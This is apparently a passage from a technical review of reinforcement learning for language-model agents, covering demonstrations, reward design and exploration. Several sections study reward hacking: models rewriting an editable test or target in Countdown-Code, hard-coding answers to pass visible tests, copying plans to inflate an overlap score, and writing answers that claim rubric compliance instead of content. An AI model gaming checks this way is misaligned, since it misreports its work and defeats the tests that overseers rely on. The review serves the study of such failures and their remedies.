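Only runs without SFT sometimes collapsed into unreadable commands. The 51.2% therefore comes from a run that did not collapse, and a developer who can afford only one run might prefer to use SFT, which scored slightly lower but has less risk of collapse. The paper describes the collapses only as occasional, so it is unclear how much SFT lowers that risk.

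The garbled output in these collapses lowered the agent's reward by 0.1 for each unreadable command, so it was not a way of avoiding penalties. The designers had also blocked an obvious shortcut by giving no credit for an answer, even a correct one, if the agent had not recorded any facts.

Yao and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and a Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion without SFT. All four of these newer models improved on two terminal benchmarks. The smallest has a quarter of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, so parameter count alone does not determine whether a model needs demonstrations. Yao and colleagues argue that stronger models already have the necessary skills and can adapt to a new command interface by following instructions. The comparison between the two generations is imprecise because the newer models were also trained with a different algorithm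 and interface.

Other projects have trained agents without demonstrations or gained little from them. AgentGym-RL, a framework for training agents on long tasks, omits supervised fine-tuning. ASTER, which trains models to reason with tools, tested three sets of demonstrations, and two of them did no better than starting without demonstrations.

### Demonstrations that a model cannot imitate

In *Plan Before Search*, Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained search agents to list sub-questions before their first search and then work through them. The agent summarises what it has found after each search. With the same reward, reinforcement learning without demonstrations produced very different results across models.

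| Starting model | Result without demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base, trained to summarise first and plan second | Learned steadily |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base, trained to plan first | Improved, then collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Wrote plans but did not follow them |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Stable for about 50 steps, then collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Reached 40.5% accuracy, then fell to about 35% |

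The 3-billion-parameter instruct model failed to learn because its attempts varied too little for training to find better ones. Its entropy started at about 0.06, compared with 0.5 for the base model of the same size. Instruction training can be a disadvantage, even though it usually makes a model's output easier for a program to read. In Qwen3-4B-Base, entropy instead rose above 2.5, the output format broke down, and the model stopped earning rewards.

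Qian and colleagues used the one model that had learned steadily to write 4,500 demonstrations for the others. For comparison, they generated another 4,500 with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model 24 times larger. They gave each target model supervised fine-tuning on one of the two sets, then the same reinforcement learning.

| Target model | Accuracy with demonstrations from the 72B model | Accuracy with demonstrations from the 3B model |
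|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Base | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 45.1%, before collapse | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 43.8%, before collapse | 45.3% |

Training of the two bottom models collapsed in several runs that used demonstrations from the larger model, and the table gives the best result before the collapse. Training was stable with demonstrations from the small model. Qian and colleagues think the larger model reasons in a style the smaller ones cannot reliably reproduce, so SFT makes them a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. That explanation fits the results, though they tested only one large model.

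Even the demonstrations that did not keep training stable improved performance. Qwen2.5-7B-Base reached 45.1% with them before collapsing, compared with 40.5% without any demonstrations.

Wei and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when they used a strong reasoning model to add long passages of reasoning to their demonstrations. The web agent reached 24.5% after SFT on these, compared with 20.0% after SFT on the plainer demonstrations. But reinforcement learning then raised it only to 30.3%, below the 33.9% it reached with the plainer ones. They suspect the model had learned rigid patterns of reasoning and explored less.

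One run in *Plan Before Search* involved reward hacking. The agent could still earn up to 0.1 for correct formatting and 0.1 for following its plan when its answer was completely wrong. An early version of the reward measured plan-following by how much the wording of each sub-question overlapped with the reasoning that followed. The model, again Qwen2.5-3B-Base, began to copy its plan into its reasoning word for word. Its average score fell from 0.6 to 0.1 around step 90.

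Qian and colleagues fixed this by awarding full marks for any overlap above 0.25. Copying had scored at most 0.075 more than an overlap at that level. Even that small difference could ruin a training run, because when every answer in a group is wrong, only such differences separate the episodes' rewards, and GRPO's normalisation enlarges them.

### Starting success and model strength

The table gives the average score before any training and the outcome of reinforcement learning without SFT. The benchmarks differ, so the scores are only roughly comparable.

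| Model and task | Starting score | Outcome without SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, websites | 6.1 | Failed to learn |
| Qwen3-8B, terminal | 5.7 | Lowest score of the four starting models |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, search | 34.9 | Learned, with occasional collapses |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, tool choice | Not given | Collapsed, behaviour unclear |

Agents with starting scores near 6 did badly without demonstrations, while the one that started near 35 did not need them to reach its best score. This is what we would expect if SFT mainly helps models that rarely succeed. But the web agent started with a far higher success rate than the Countdown model, so an average success rate can be misleading when the successes are concentrated on a few easy tasks.

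A good starting score is not enough to keep training stable. Some of the search agent's runs collapsed even though it could already answer a third of its questions at the start. A stronger model helps most when it can reliably format commands, and a newer model with two billion parameters may do this better than an older one with eight billion.

None of the runs in the table provides clear evidence of reward hacking, possibly in part because of the rewards used. The web and terminal agents got 0 for any failure, so they had nothing to gain by giving up. Only the tool-choice reward made doing nothing better than a clumsy attempt, and the agent's behaviour in that run remains unknown.

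## When supervised fine-tuning introduces or worsens reward hacking

The demonstrations used to fine-tune the terminal agents may have made it easier for the agents to stop early. In other cases, the demonstrations contain actual cheating, and SFT makes cheating more likely along with every other behaviour in the demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning can then amplify the cheating. Suppose a checker gives 1 for either a correct answer or a certain trick, and 0 for anything else. If one reply in a group of eight uses the trick and the rest fail, that reply's GRPO advantage is +2.65, the same as a correct answer would get. If the other seven replies are all correct, its advantage is zero. The trick's advantage is often positive and never negative, so training often reinforces it.

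How often GRPO can reinforce the trick depends on how often the model tries it. With groups of eight replies, if the model tries it once in 10,000 replies, about one group in 1,250 contains an example to reinforce. If demonstrations raise the rate to one in 100, about one group in 13 contains one.

Under a KL penalty, the damage should be greatest on problems where the fine-tuned model cheats far more often than it succeeds. The formula for the best policy multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model by a factor that depends only on the return. Correct answers and tricks have the same return, so their ratio stays what it was after SFT. If the fine-tuned model solves a problem half the time and cheats on it 1% of the time, the best policy under a weak penalty cheats about 2% of the time. If the model still cheats 1% of the time but solves the problem only 0.1% of the time,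 the best policy cheats about 91% of the time.

A model that learns a trick on hard problems can start using it on easy ones, even though by this calculation it should go on solving the problems it is good at. This can happen because a neural network uses the same weights for every problem, and a trick can have the same wording each time, while every solution is different.

### A test file that the model can edit

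*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the Countdown number game into a small programming task. The model receives two Python files and has to return both. One lists the numbers and the target, with a blank for the expression, and the other contains the function that checks the expression. The model can fill in the blank honestly, but it can also change the target or rewrite the function to accept anything.

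The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the original target using each of the original numbers once. Training uses the proxy reward and a basic formatting reward, but not the true reward. A reply counts as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0, which can be checked exactly with simple arithmetic. The prompt lists a passing test and the right format as requirements for reward, and it doesn't forbid editing the test. This probably makes cheating more likely than it would be if the prompt explicitly forbade it.

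The demonstrations came from OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 of its attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to clean such data. About 190 of these (1.2%) were hacks. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes rewrote the check when it couldn't find a solution.

Researchers first applied GRPO without SFT to eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Six improved at the real task without learning to cheat; the exceptions were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For most of these models, an editable test was therefore not enough to produce reward hacking within the length of the run.

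Next they took the models that had not cheated, fine-tuned them on the o4-mini demonstrations, and repeated the reinforcement learning. All of them started this second run with a hacking rate near zero. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then reached 80–90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. Their true reward fell as the cheating spread, which means they had stopped using an ability they already had. Of the other models, Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

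The demonstrations may also have determined how the models cheated. In one puzzle, the numbers were 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target was 57. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B left the expression empty and replaced the checking function, as o4-mini had done in some of its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, worked out that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175. Each model used its method in nearly all of its hacks. The models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of SFT, but the larger model is unlikely to have arrived at the demonstrated method by itself.

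### Cheating on other programming tasks

Khalifa and colleagues then tested three of the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The models could see up to three tests per problem, and the rest were hidden. The researchers used another language model, GPT-5-nano, to look for solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned a fixed answer chosen to pass them. The table gives the share of such solutions among those that passed the visible tests.

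| Model | Before training | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |

The third model, Qwen3-8B, was still at 3% after SFT and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning, so nearly all of its increase came from the second stage. In one problem, the program had to find the largest divisor of $n$ smaller than $n$. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The trained Qwen2.5-7B wrote a function that always returned 1, with a comment that this would make the test pass.

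On harder problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, the rates after training were lower, at 10–14%. GPT-5-nano's labels agreed with human labels in 75–97% of cases, depending on the model and the problem set, so small differences between rates mean little, but the increase from 3% to 38% is too large to dismiss as labelling error.

It is less clear how much of the transfer comes from the contaminated demonstrations. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the highest rate, but it also learned to cheat on Countdown without any SFT. The HumanEval prompt used the same two-file layout as the training task, which makes the transfer less surprising than it would be in an ordinary programming session. Still, the models overrode the test on Countdown but wrote answers to fit it on HumanEval, so they had learned something broader than one line of code.

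### How many hacks are enough

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the smaller models had resisted hacking only because they saw too few hacks. They built three sets of 2,000 demonstrations, in which hacks made up 5%, 10% or 20%. After reinforcement learning, Llama-3.2-3B cheated about 80% of the time with all three sets, though it reached that rate at different speeds. With the 5% set, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. With the 10% and 20% sets, both Qwen models reached 45–52%.

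Llama-3.2-3B had stayed below 20% after SFT on the full data, which contained about 190 hacks. The 5% set contained only 100. The share of hacks evidently mattered more than their number. However, the 5% set also had about 13,500 fewer honest solutions, so the model may have hacked more because it had less practice at solving the puzzles.

Oddly, Qwen2.5-3B cheated about 60% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but only about 19% of the time when SFT on the 5% set came first. Khalifa and colleagues don't discuss this difference, and the two figures come from different kinds of measurement. If the difference is real, SFT on slightly contaminated data reduced cheating in a model already prone to it, presumably because 95% of the demonstrations showed it how to solve the puzzle.

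Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when hacks take over. They divide replies into correct ones ($G$), hacks that the checker accepts ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each kind, $\bar s$ is the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction of change in the weights that makes such replies more likely fastest. Let $q$ be the share of hacks among accepted replies. If the checker accepts every correct reply and training follows the exact gradient, $q$ grows when

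$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The part containing $q$ is never negative and grows as hacks become more common. The other part is positive when the change that favours correct replies over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct replies.

In the simplest case, the model has three possible replies, one of each kind, each with its own logit. The condition then becomes $2q - 1 > 0$, so the share of hacks grows only if hacks already make up more than half of the accepted replies. On that basis, the share should not have grown in a model trained on data with 1.2% hacks, but it did in Qwen2.5-7B, probably for two reasons. The model may have solved so few of the hardest puzzles that hacks were the majority of its accepted replies there, and its shared weights could then have spread hacking to the other puzzles.

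Moya and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace each of six digits with two others according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer. The checker tested only the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose first ten included at least one error, so copying the hint was a hack. They ran SFT on one of two mixtures of correct solutions, copied hints and wrong answers, followed by 20 rounds of GRPO. The table gives averages over five runs on test problems.

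| Demonstrations (correct / hacks / wrong) | Stage | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% / 40% | After SFT | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| | After GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | After SFT | 80.5% | 31.2% |
| | After GRPO | 98.8% | 0.5% |

Reinforcement learning clearly amplified a hack that SFT had taught. After only 320 sampled replies per run, acceptance had risen to almost 100% and correct answers had nearly disappeared.

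The result held for both mixtures, so it doesn't depend on one particular starting point. The two runs can't show how much contamination is dangerous, because both mixtures contain as many hacks as correct solutions and neither provides a hack-free baseline. After SFT, hacks made up 56% and 61% of accepted replies, so both models started RL above the one-half threshold of the simplest case. Moya and colleagues point out that changing the mixture changes the gradients in other ways, so the difference between the two runs can't be attributed to the starting share of hacks.

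Their simulations of a simpler choice problem did vary the share of hacks among the choices accepted at the start. When that share was 50%, correctness fell throughout training. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 10% it kept rising until the simulation ended. A small share of hacks can therefore be harmless in some settings, though the Countdown-Code results are a reason not to rely on that.

### Answers that praise themselves

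The hacks in the Countdown-Code demonstrations were easy to count. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case, where a language model grades written answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. For a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature, an answer might earn 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water isn't always 7. The judge, Qwen3-32B, decides which criteria the answer meets, and the total points become the reward.

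Wang and colleagues compared two ways to prepare a model for this training. Both use a larger teacher model that can see the rubric. In the SFT version, the teacher writes complete answers and the student learns to reproduce them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself, without seeing the rubric. At each token, the teacher gives its own probabilities for what should come next, and the student moves its probabilities towards them. The loss is

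$$L_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,r}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,r,y_{<t})\,\Big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)\right],$$

where $x$ is the question, $r$ the rubric and $y$ the student's answer. As in reinforcement learning, the training text comes from the student, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. As in SFT, every token provides a lesson. But the lesson is a whole set of probabilities, whereas a demonstration shows only the one token that the teacher happened to write.

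After 600 steps of reinforcement learning on RubricHub Science, a set of science questions, the model that started from SFT often described its answer instead of giving one. When asked to derive a probability distribution, it wrote that the distribution "is derived", that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that the answer met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this response full marks. The model that started from on-policy distillation wrote out formulas and scored 0.648.

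Wang and colleagues searched the answers for such phrases. They then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to ignore unsupported claims and quote the text that met each criterion.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Flagged answers | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

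By then the reward could do little to correct the habit. For 41.2% of the questions, all eight answers sampled from the SFT-initialised model received full marks, so GRPO training on the rubric score could not favour the real answers among them.

The likely source is the teacher's instructions. Wang and colleagues told the teacher to maximise its score under the rubric without mentioning the rubric. They suggest that some of its answers included claims of compliance alongside real content, and that reinforcement learning then favoured these claims because the judge accepted them as evidence. They don't report how common the claims were in the demonstrations, so this explanation is less certain than the one for Countdown-Code.

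A second experiment also complicates it. They asked the teacher for a complete answer and dropped the instruction to maximise the score. After SFT and reinforcement learning, the student produced outlines. Its answer on why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting included instructions to "provide a quantitative example" and to discuss performance, and received 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a search for such outlines flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362. The new instructions changed the form of the hack but did not prevent it. If a judge gives credit for outlines, the student will probably produce some that are rewarded, whatever the teacher is told.

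On RubricHub Science, SFT before reinforcement learning still led to higher scores than reinforcement learning alone when Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini grade answers to held-out questions, with instructions to ignore unsupported claims. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.651 with reinforcement learning alone, 0.815 with SFT first and 0.829 with on-policy distillation first. For Qwen2.5-3B, the scores were 0.620, 0.682 and 0.735. The gap between the two kinds of preparation is far smaller here than in the regraded training answers, so its size must depend heavily on the judge, the questions or the point in training. Wang and colleagues don't give the share of flagged answers for reinforcement learning alone, and models trained that way might have learned to make the same claims.

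### Higher training reward without better results

Honest demonstrations can also cause training reward to overstate what an agent has learned. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron 3 Nano, a four-billion-parameter model, to handle airline and shop customers in a simulation called τ²-Bench. SFT on demonstrations from a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, raised success on held-out tasks from 47.8% to 53.3%.

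Zeng and colleagues then ran 300 steps of GRPO from both the original model and the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model earned more reward during training, but its success on held-out tasks fell back to the level of the run without SFT. The demonstrations covered the same tasks as reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that SFT taught patterns specific to those tasks, which reinforcement learning then strengthened.

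This looks more like overfitting than reward hacking, since the paper reports no exploit and the agent may well have completed the training tasks as intended. But a developer who watches only the training reward could not tell the two apart. The evidence also comes from only one model and one benchmark.

A third run began from a different kind of SFT. The student attempted each task, and the larger model marked its wrong actions, explained the errors and supplied better actions. The student then learned to write the explanation and the correction with its own mistake still in context. After reinforcement learning, this version scored about five percentage points higher on held-out tasks than either of the other two runs.

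In WebShop, the simulated online shop, SFT on the larger model's episodes lowered the students' success rate before reinforcement learning began. The untrained students bought a suitable item in 24–43% of episodes, and the larger model in 53%. After SFT, the students succeeded in only 15–19%, because they kept searching until they ran out of turns and never bought anything. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the students had learned how the larger model searches but not when it stops. Training on explanations and corrections of their own mistakes raised their success rate to 59–65%.

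An agent that searches endlessly earns no reward, so it isn't reward hacking. It would still be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning, because it never buys anything and so gets the same score in every episode.

### Choosing demonstrations

Developers train deployed models on very large numbers of demonstrations, but these models still cheat at widely differing rates. As of December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* recorded cheating in 0.8% of test runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Large-scale supervised training therefore does not always prevent cheating, though these figures don't show which part of the training was responsible.

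Countdown-Code most clearly supports checking demonstrations with a stricter test than the reward. Filtering them with the reward's own test keeps every successful hack and can raise the share of hacks by discarding honest failures. If a teacher solves 20% of its tasks, cheats on 1% and fails the rest, this filtering raises the share of hacks from 1% to almost 5%.

Moya and colleagues prove a general version of this. A monitor limited to the prompts, the replies and the checker's verdicts cannot tell whether the accepted replies are correct, because the training record looks the same either way. In their digit task, they checked a random quarter of the accepted replies for true correctness, about 72 checks per run, and used the results to push the model away from hacks. The model finished with 95.2% correct answers instead of 2.2%.

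Khalifa and colleagues applied the stricter check before SFT, removing every hack from the o4-mini demonstrations. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the rest and ran the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of the remedies they tried. Adding warnings to the prompt after SFT on data containing hacks also suppressed hacking, but the true reward settled near 0.4 with a mild warning and fell to zero with a strict one.

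Filtering needs a reliable way to recognise a hack. In this task, an exact calculation can detect one. Comparing the returned files with the originals would also work, since every hack requires changing the test, the numbers or the target. Written answers often have no equally reliable check. Filtering also may not help every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not cheat without SFT, so clean demonstrations only had to avoid teaching it to cheat. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct found a hack on its own, and Khalifa and colleagues did not test whether clean demonstrations would have stopped it.

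Picking the demonstrations with the highest scores is a poor substitute for checking them. Wang and colleagues had their teacher model write eight answers to each of 4,500 health questions, then fine-tuned student models on either the four answers the judge rated best or the four it rated worst. After 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the two groups of students scored about the same.

Results from the terminal agents trained on diverse demonstrations suggest that variety helps when it adds skills the agent would otherwise lack. More varied wording may not be enough. When Wang and colleagues sampled the teacher's answers more randomly, the student's output became more varied, but its reward after 200 steps of reinforcement learning was 0.709, compared with 0.711 with the ordinary answers.

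Demonstrations close to the student's own behaviour have generally worked better. On-policy distillation and Zeng and colleagues' corrections both start from text the student wrote, and both led to better results after reinforcement learning than copying a stronger model did. The search agents described earlier also trained more stably on a small model's demonstrations than on a much larger model's. Including expert episodes can still help. On the customer-service tasks, an equal mix of expert episodes and corrections worked better than either alone for two small Gemma models, though not for Nemotron.

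A student's own outputs need the same checking as a teacher's. If a developer had collected Countdown-Code attempts from the trained Qwen2.5-3B and kept those that passed the test, more than half of the kept attempts would have changed the puzzle's target.

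## Changing the reward or the exploration instead of the starting policy

SFT helps the weak agent in the imaginary puzzle by raising its success rate enough that trying has a higher expected return than quitting. A developer can also leave the agent as it is and lower the success rate at which trying becomes the better choice, or help the agent find solutions during training that it would rarely find alone.

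### Changing the returns for quitting and failing

The table compares five reward schemes for the same weak agent, which quits 5% of its episodes and solves 2% of the puzzles it tries. A positive gradient on quitting means exact policy-gradient training makes quitting more common. The last column gives the advantage GRPO computes for one quit when the other three attempts in the group fail, which is the usual case.

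| Scheme | Solve / fail / quit | Break-even success rate | Gradient on quitting | GRPO advantage of quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 / −50 / −1 | 54% | +2.24 | +1.73 |
| No move penalty | 50 / 0 / 0 | 0% | −0.05 | 0 |
| Quitting returns −50 | 40 / −50 / −50 | 0% | −0.09 | 0 |
| Quitting costs an extra 50 | 40 / −50 / −51 | None | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| Move penalty of 0.02 | 49.8 / −1 / −0.02 | 1.9% | −0.002 | +1.73 |

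Without the move penalty, quitting and failing both return 0, so GRPO learns nothing from a group in which no episode solves the puzzle. About 93% of groups of four are like this, so the agent learns slowly, but what it learns comes from solved episodes. It also loses its incentive to solve puzzles in few moves, which the developer can restore by applying the penalty only to solved episodes.

Making quitting return −50 has much the same effect. An extra 50-point penalty only for quitting makes it one point worse than failing, and GRPO's normalisation turns that one-point difference into the strongest possible push against quitting. This may be what happened in the lava puzzle, where walking into the lava scored slightly worse than surviving without reaching the goal. However, the penalty doesn't apply to an agent that gives up by stepping back and forth for 50 moves, which gets the same −50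 as one that searched for a solution and failed.

Shrinking the move penalty is much less effective than removing it. At 0.02 per move, trying is barely worthwhile for the weak agent, and the exact gradient no longer favours quitting. But under GRPO, a quit that returns −0.02 in a group with three failures that each return −1 still gets an advantage of +1.73. Averaged over the possible results of the three tries, the advantage of quitting falls only from 1.65 to 1.60. The size of the penalty would matter again if the developer left out the division by the standard deviation.

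A third option is to start without the penalty and phase it in as the agent improves. With a penalty of $c$ per move, trying has a higher expected return than quitting as long as

$$c < \frac{50p}{49 - 40p}.$$

The largest tolerable penalty is therefore about 0.02 at a success rate of 2%, 0.11 at 10%, 0.32 at 25% and 0.86 at 50%. With GRPO, the penalty must start later in training. For a group of four with one quit, even a tiny penalty favours quitting until the success rate reaches about 33%, and the full penalty favours it until about 52%. These thresholds apply to each puzzle separately, so an agent that solves 70% of puzzles on average may still learn to quit the hardest ones.

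Some evidence for phasing in comes from tasks other than puzzles. In *Translate-R1*, delaying the penalty for using translations until the model could manage without them worked far better in low-resource languages than a flat penalty. In KARL, half the questions early in training used a reward that didn't favour abstaining, which helped to prevent the abstention trap. Çağatan and Zhao did not test either kind of change on the island, where the obvious experiment would be to restore the missing penalty for drowning.

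### Potential-based shaping

Developers often add small rewards for progress, such as a point for each step towards the goal. These can create new exploits, because an agent may step forward and back to collect the same point repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward. The safe form uses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to every state of the task. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ then earns an extra

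$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma = 1$, any route that returns to its starting point earns no extra reward in total. In Boat Race, the 3 points for entering an arrow square don't have this form, because the boat keeps them when it backs out.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding $F$ never changes which policy is optimal. They also proved that no other added reward of this kind is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged in every environment, so a developer who uses any other has to know more about the task.

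The guarantee covers the optimal policy, which in the imaginary puzzle was always to solve it. A weak agent can still get a higher expected return by quitting. Suppose $\Phi$ is minus the number of moves to the goal, so the start has a potential of −10, and every ended episode has a potential of 0. An agent that walks to the goal gains ten extra points, one per move. An agent that quits gains the same ten at once, because its potential goes from −10 to 0. A failed episode also gains ten in total. The returns become 50 for solving the puzzle, −40 for failing and 9 for quitting, so the break-even success rate is still 49/90.

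GRPO compares episodes from the same starting point, so the extra ten points cancel out and the advantages don't change. Exact policy gradients don't change either, because shaping shifts the expected return of every action in a state by the same amount. Shaping can help in practice only when the algorithm scores individual moves with inaccurate estimates, as PPO does early in training.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied learners that store Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. For these learners, shaping with $\Phi$ leads to the same updates as adding $\Phi$ to the initial Q-values and leaving the reward alone, so the reward change acts as a change of starting point. A language model trained with GRPO has no Q-values to initialise, so it can't benefit from shaping in this way.

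### Partial credit as a warm-up

Partial credit does change the returns that GRPO compares. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used partial credit to train a model on programs that it could not write at all. The programs come from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers turned the game into a small programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. In the HAS family of problems, a program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

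Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the HAS problems in 128 attempts at each. GRPO with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise made no progress, since all attempts scored the same. When the reward was the share of tests passed, it rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, but fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test.

Sun and colleagues succeeded by using the two rewards in sequence. They trained the model with partial credit for about 100 steps, then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed every test. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the final model solved the whole family, including the 100 test problems. Each step used 768 programs, so even a 0.1% success rate would have given GRPO nearly one correct program per step to reinforce.

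The sudden rise also appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model and on two other sets of problems. The warm-up is less reliable. On a harder Manufactoria family, PREPEND, partial credit rose modestly and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. On a family that the model could occasionally solve from the start, the warm-up made training faster and steadier but wasn't essential. Training first on easier families could replace the warm-up, but only if they were closely related to the target family. Practice at matching patterns led to near-complete mastery of HAS, but about equally difficult practice at reading tapes as numbers did not.

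Partial credit can itself create a shortcut. If half of the test tapes should be rejected, a program that rejects every tape scores 0.5 without looking for the pattern. Such a shortcut would produce the early plateau, but so could a model that had learned part of the real method. Switching to the all-or-nothing reward stops rewarding partial answers, which is a useful safeguard because partial credit led the terminal agents to stop early. But if the warm-up has made the model write nearly the same wrong program every time, the all-or-nothing reward has no correct program to reinforce.

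None of these runs involved penalty avoidance. A failed program scored 0 at worst, so the reward gave no incentive to give up. The warm-up solved the problem of missing reward signal.

### Starting from part of a solution

A developer who has solutions can also give the model the start of one, so that it continues from a point where it can succeed. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) did this for competition mathematics in *POPE*. They gathered problems that had human-written solutions and that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each problem, they looked for the shortest opening section of the solution from which the model could finish correctly at least once. Half of the training prompts included this opening and an instruction to continue from it, and the other half gave the problem alone. GRPO trained the model only on the text it wrote itself, so it was not trained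 to reproduce the human solutions.

The table shows results on the hard training problems without any help.

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning with partial solutions (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% |
| SFT on openings that the model had completed correctly | 5.1% | 24.5% |

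Reinforcement learning alone did fairly well here, probably because the problems were not quite impossible for the model, which solved a few of them when Qu and colleagues retested it. Partial solutions helped more when training also included easy problems. With 1,000 easy problems added, single-attempt success on the hard ones was 2.2% without partial solutions and 14.0% with them. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop in success without partial solutions to ray interference, an effect Schaul and colleagues had described, in which progress on one skill holds back another.

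The two SFT results are hard to interpret because Qu and colleagues describe both baselines as SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but present a separate experiment as the test of what reinforcement learning adds. In that experiment, they started reinforcement learning from the model fine-tuned on openings and its own correct completions. Its entropy dropped and stayed low, and it solved fewer of the hard problems than the model trained with POPE. They attribute this to SFT narrowing the model's choices, so that its attempts became near-copies of one another and rarely found a new approach. Stopping SFT early did not help, because the model then wrote reliably in neither its own style nor the human one.

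This is good evidence that SFT can be the wrong way to use a set of solutions. But the model already knew how to present an answer and reason at length, so it had little to learn about format from SFT. An agent that can't yet write valid commands might benefit much more from SFT.

Qu and colleagues also tried encouraging exploration without giving the model solutions. An entropy bonus made the model's output increasingly random and helped it solve hardly any more problems, much as the bonus had failed in the gridworlds. Rewarding the model for at least one success among several attempts, instead of for each success, made results worse.

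To find out why help on one prompt carries over to another, Qu and colleagues told the model not to restate or revisit the opening steps it was given. It then did better on prompts with openings and worse on those without. They conclude that going back over the given steps teaches the model to reach similar positions by itself.

In a puzzle with move penalties, the opening would have to be longer than the rule in *POPE* suggests. An opening that produces an occasional success is enough when failures carry no penalty, but here quitting would still be the better choice. The weak agent gets about 68% of its moves right. If the program makes the first seven of the ten moves without penalty, the agent solves the puzzle about 31% of the time. With 43 moves left, a failure returns −43 and a solution 47, so the agent would need to succeed 47% of the time to do better than quitting. If the program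 makes nine moves, the agent succeeds 68% of the time and needs only 44%.

### Searching for better episodes

If nobody has solutions, a simulator may help find them. In *TSR* (trajectory-search rollouts), Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) let the program try several moves at each turn and keep the most promising ones. In their main version, beam search, the program keeps two unfinished episodes at a time. The model proposes a total of four next moves for them, the program carries out all four, and the two episodes with the highest reward so far continue. The model then trains on the finished episodes. The final agent plays without the search.

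The search suits Sokoban, where one bad push can trap a box in a corner permanently. The reward gives 1 for each box on a target, −1 for each box off target, 10 for finishing and −0.1 for each action. Djuhera and colleagues trained two instruct models with PPO, without demonstrations, and compared the search with ordinary sampling. Both methods used the filter from *RAGEN*, which keeps the puzzles with the most varied results.

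| Sokoban success rate | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.9% | 16.0% |
| Ordinary sampling | 29.0% | 43.7% |
| Keeping the best 16 of 32 complete episodes | 33.3% | 47.7% |
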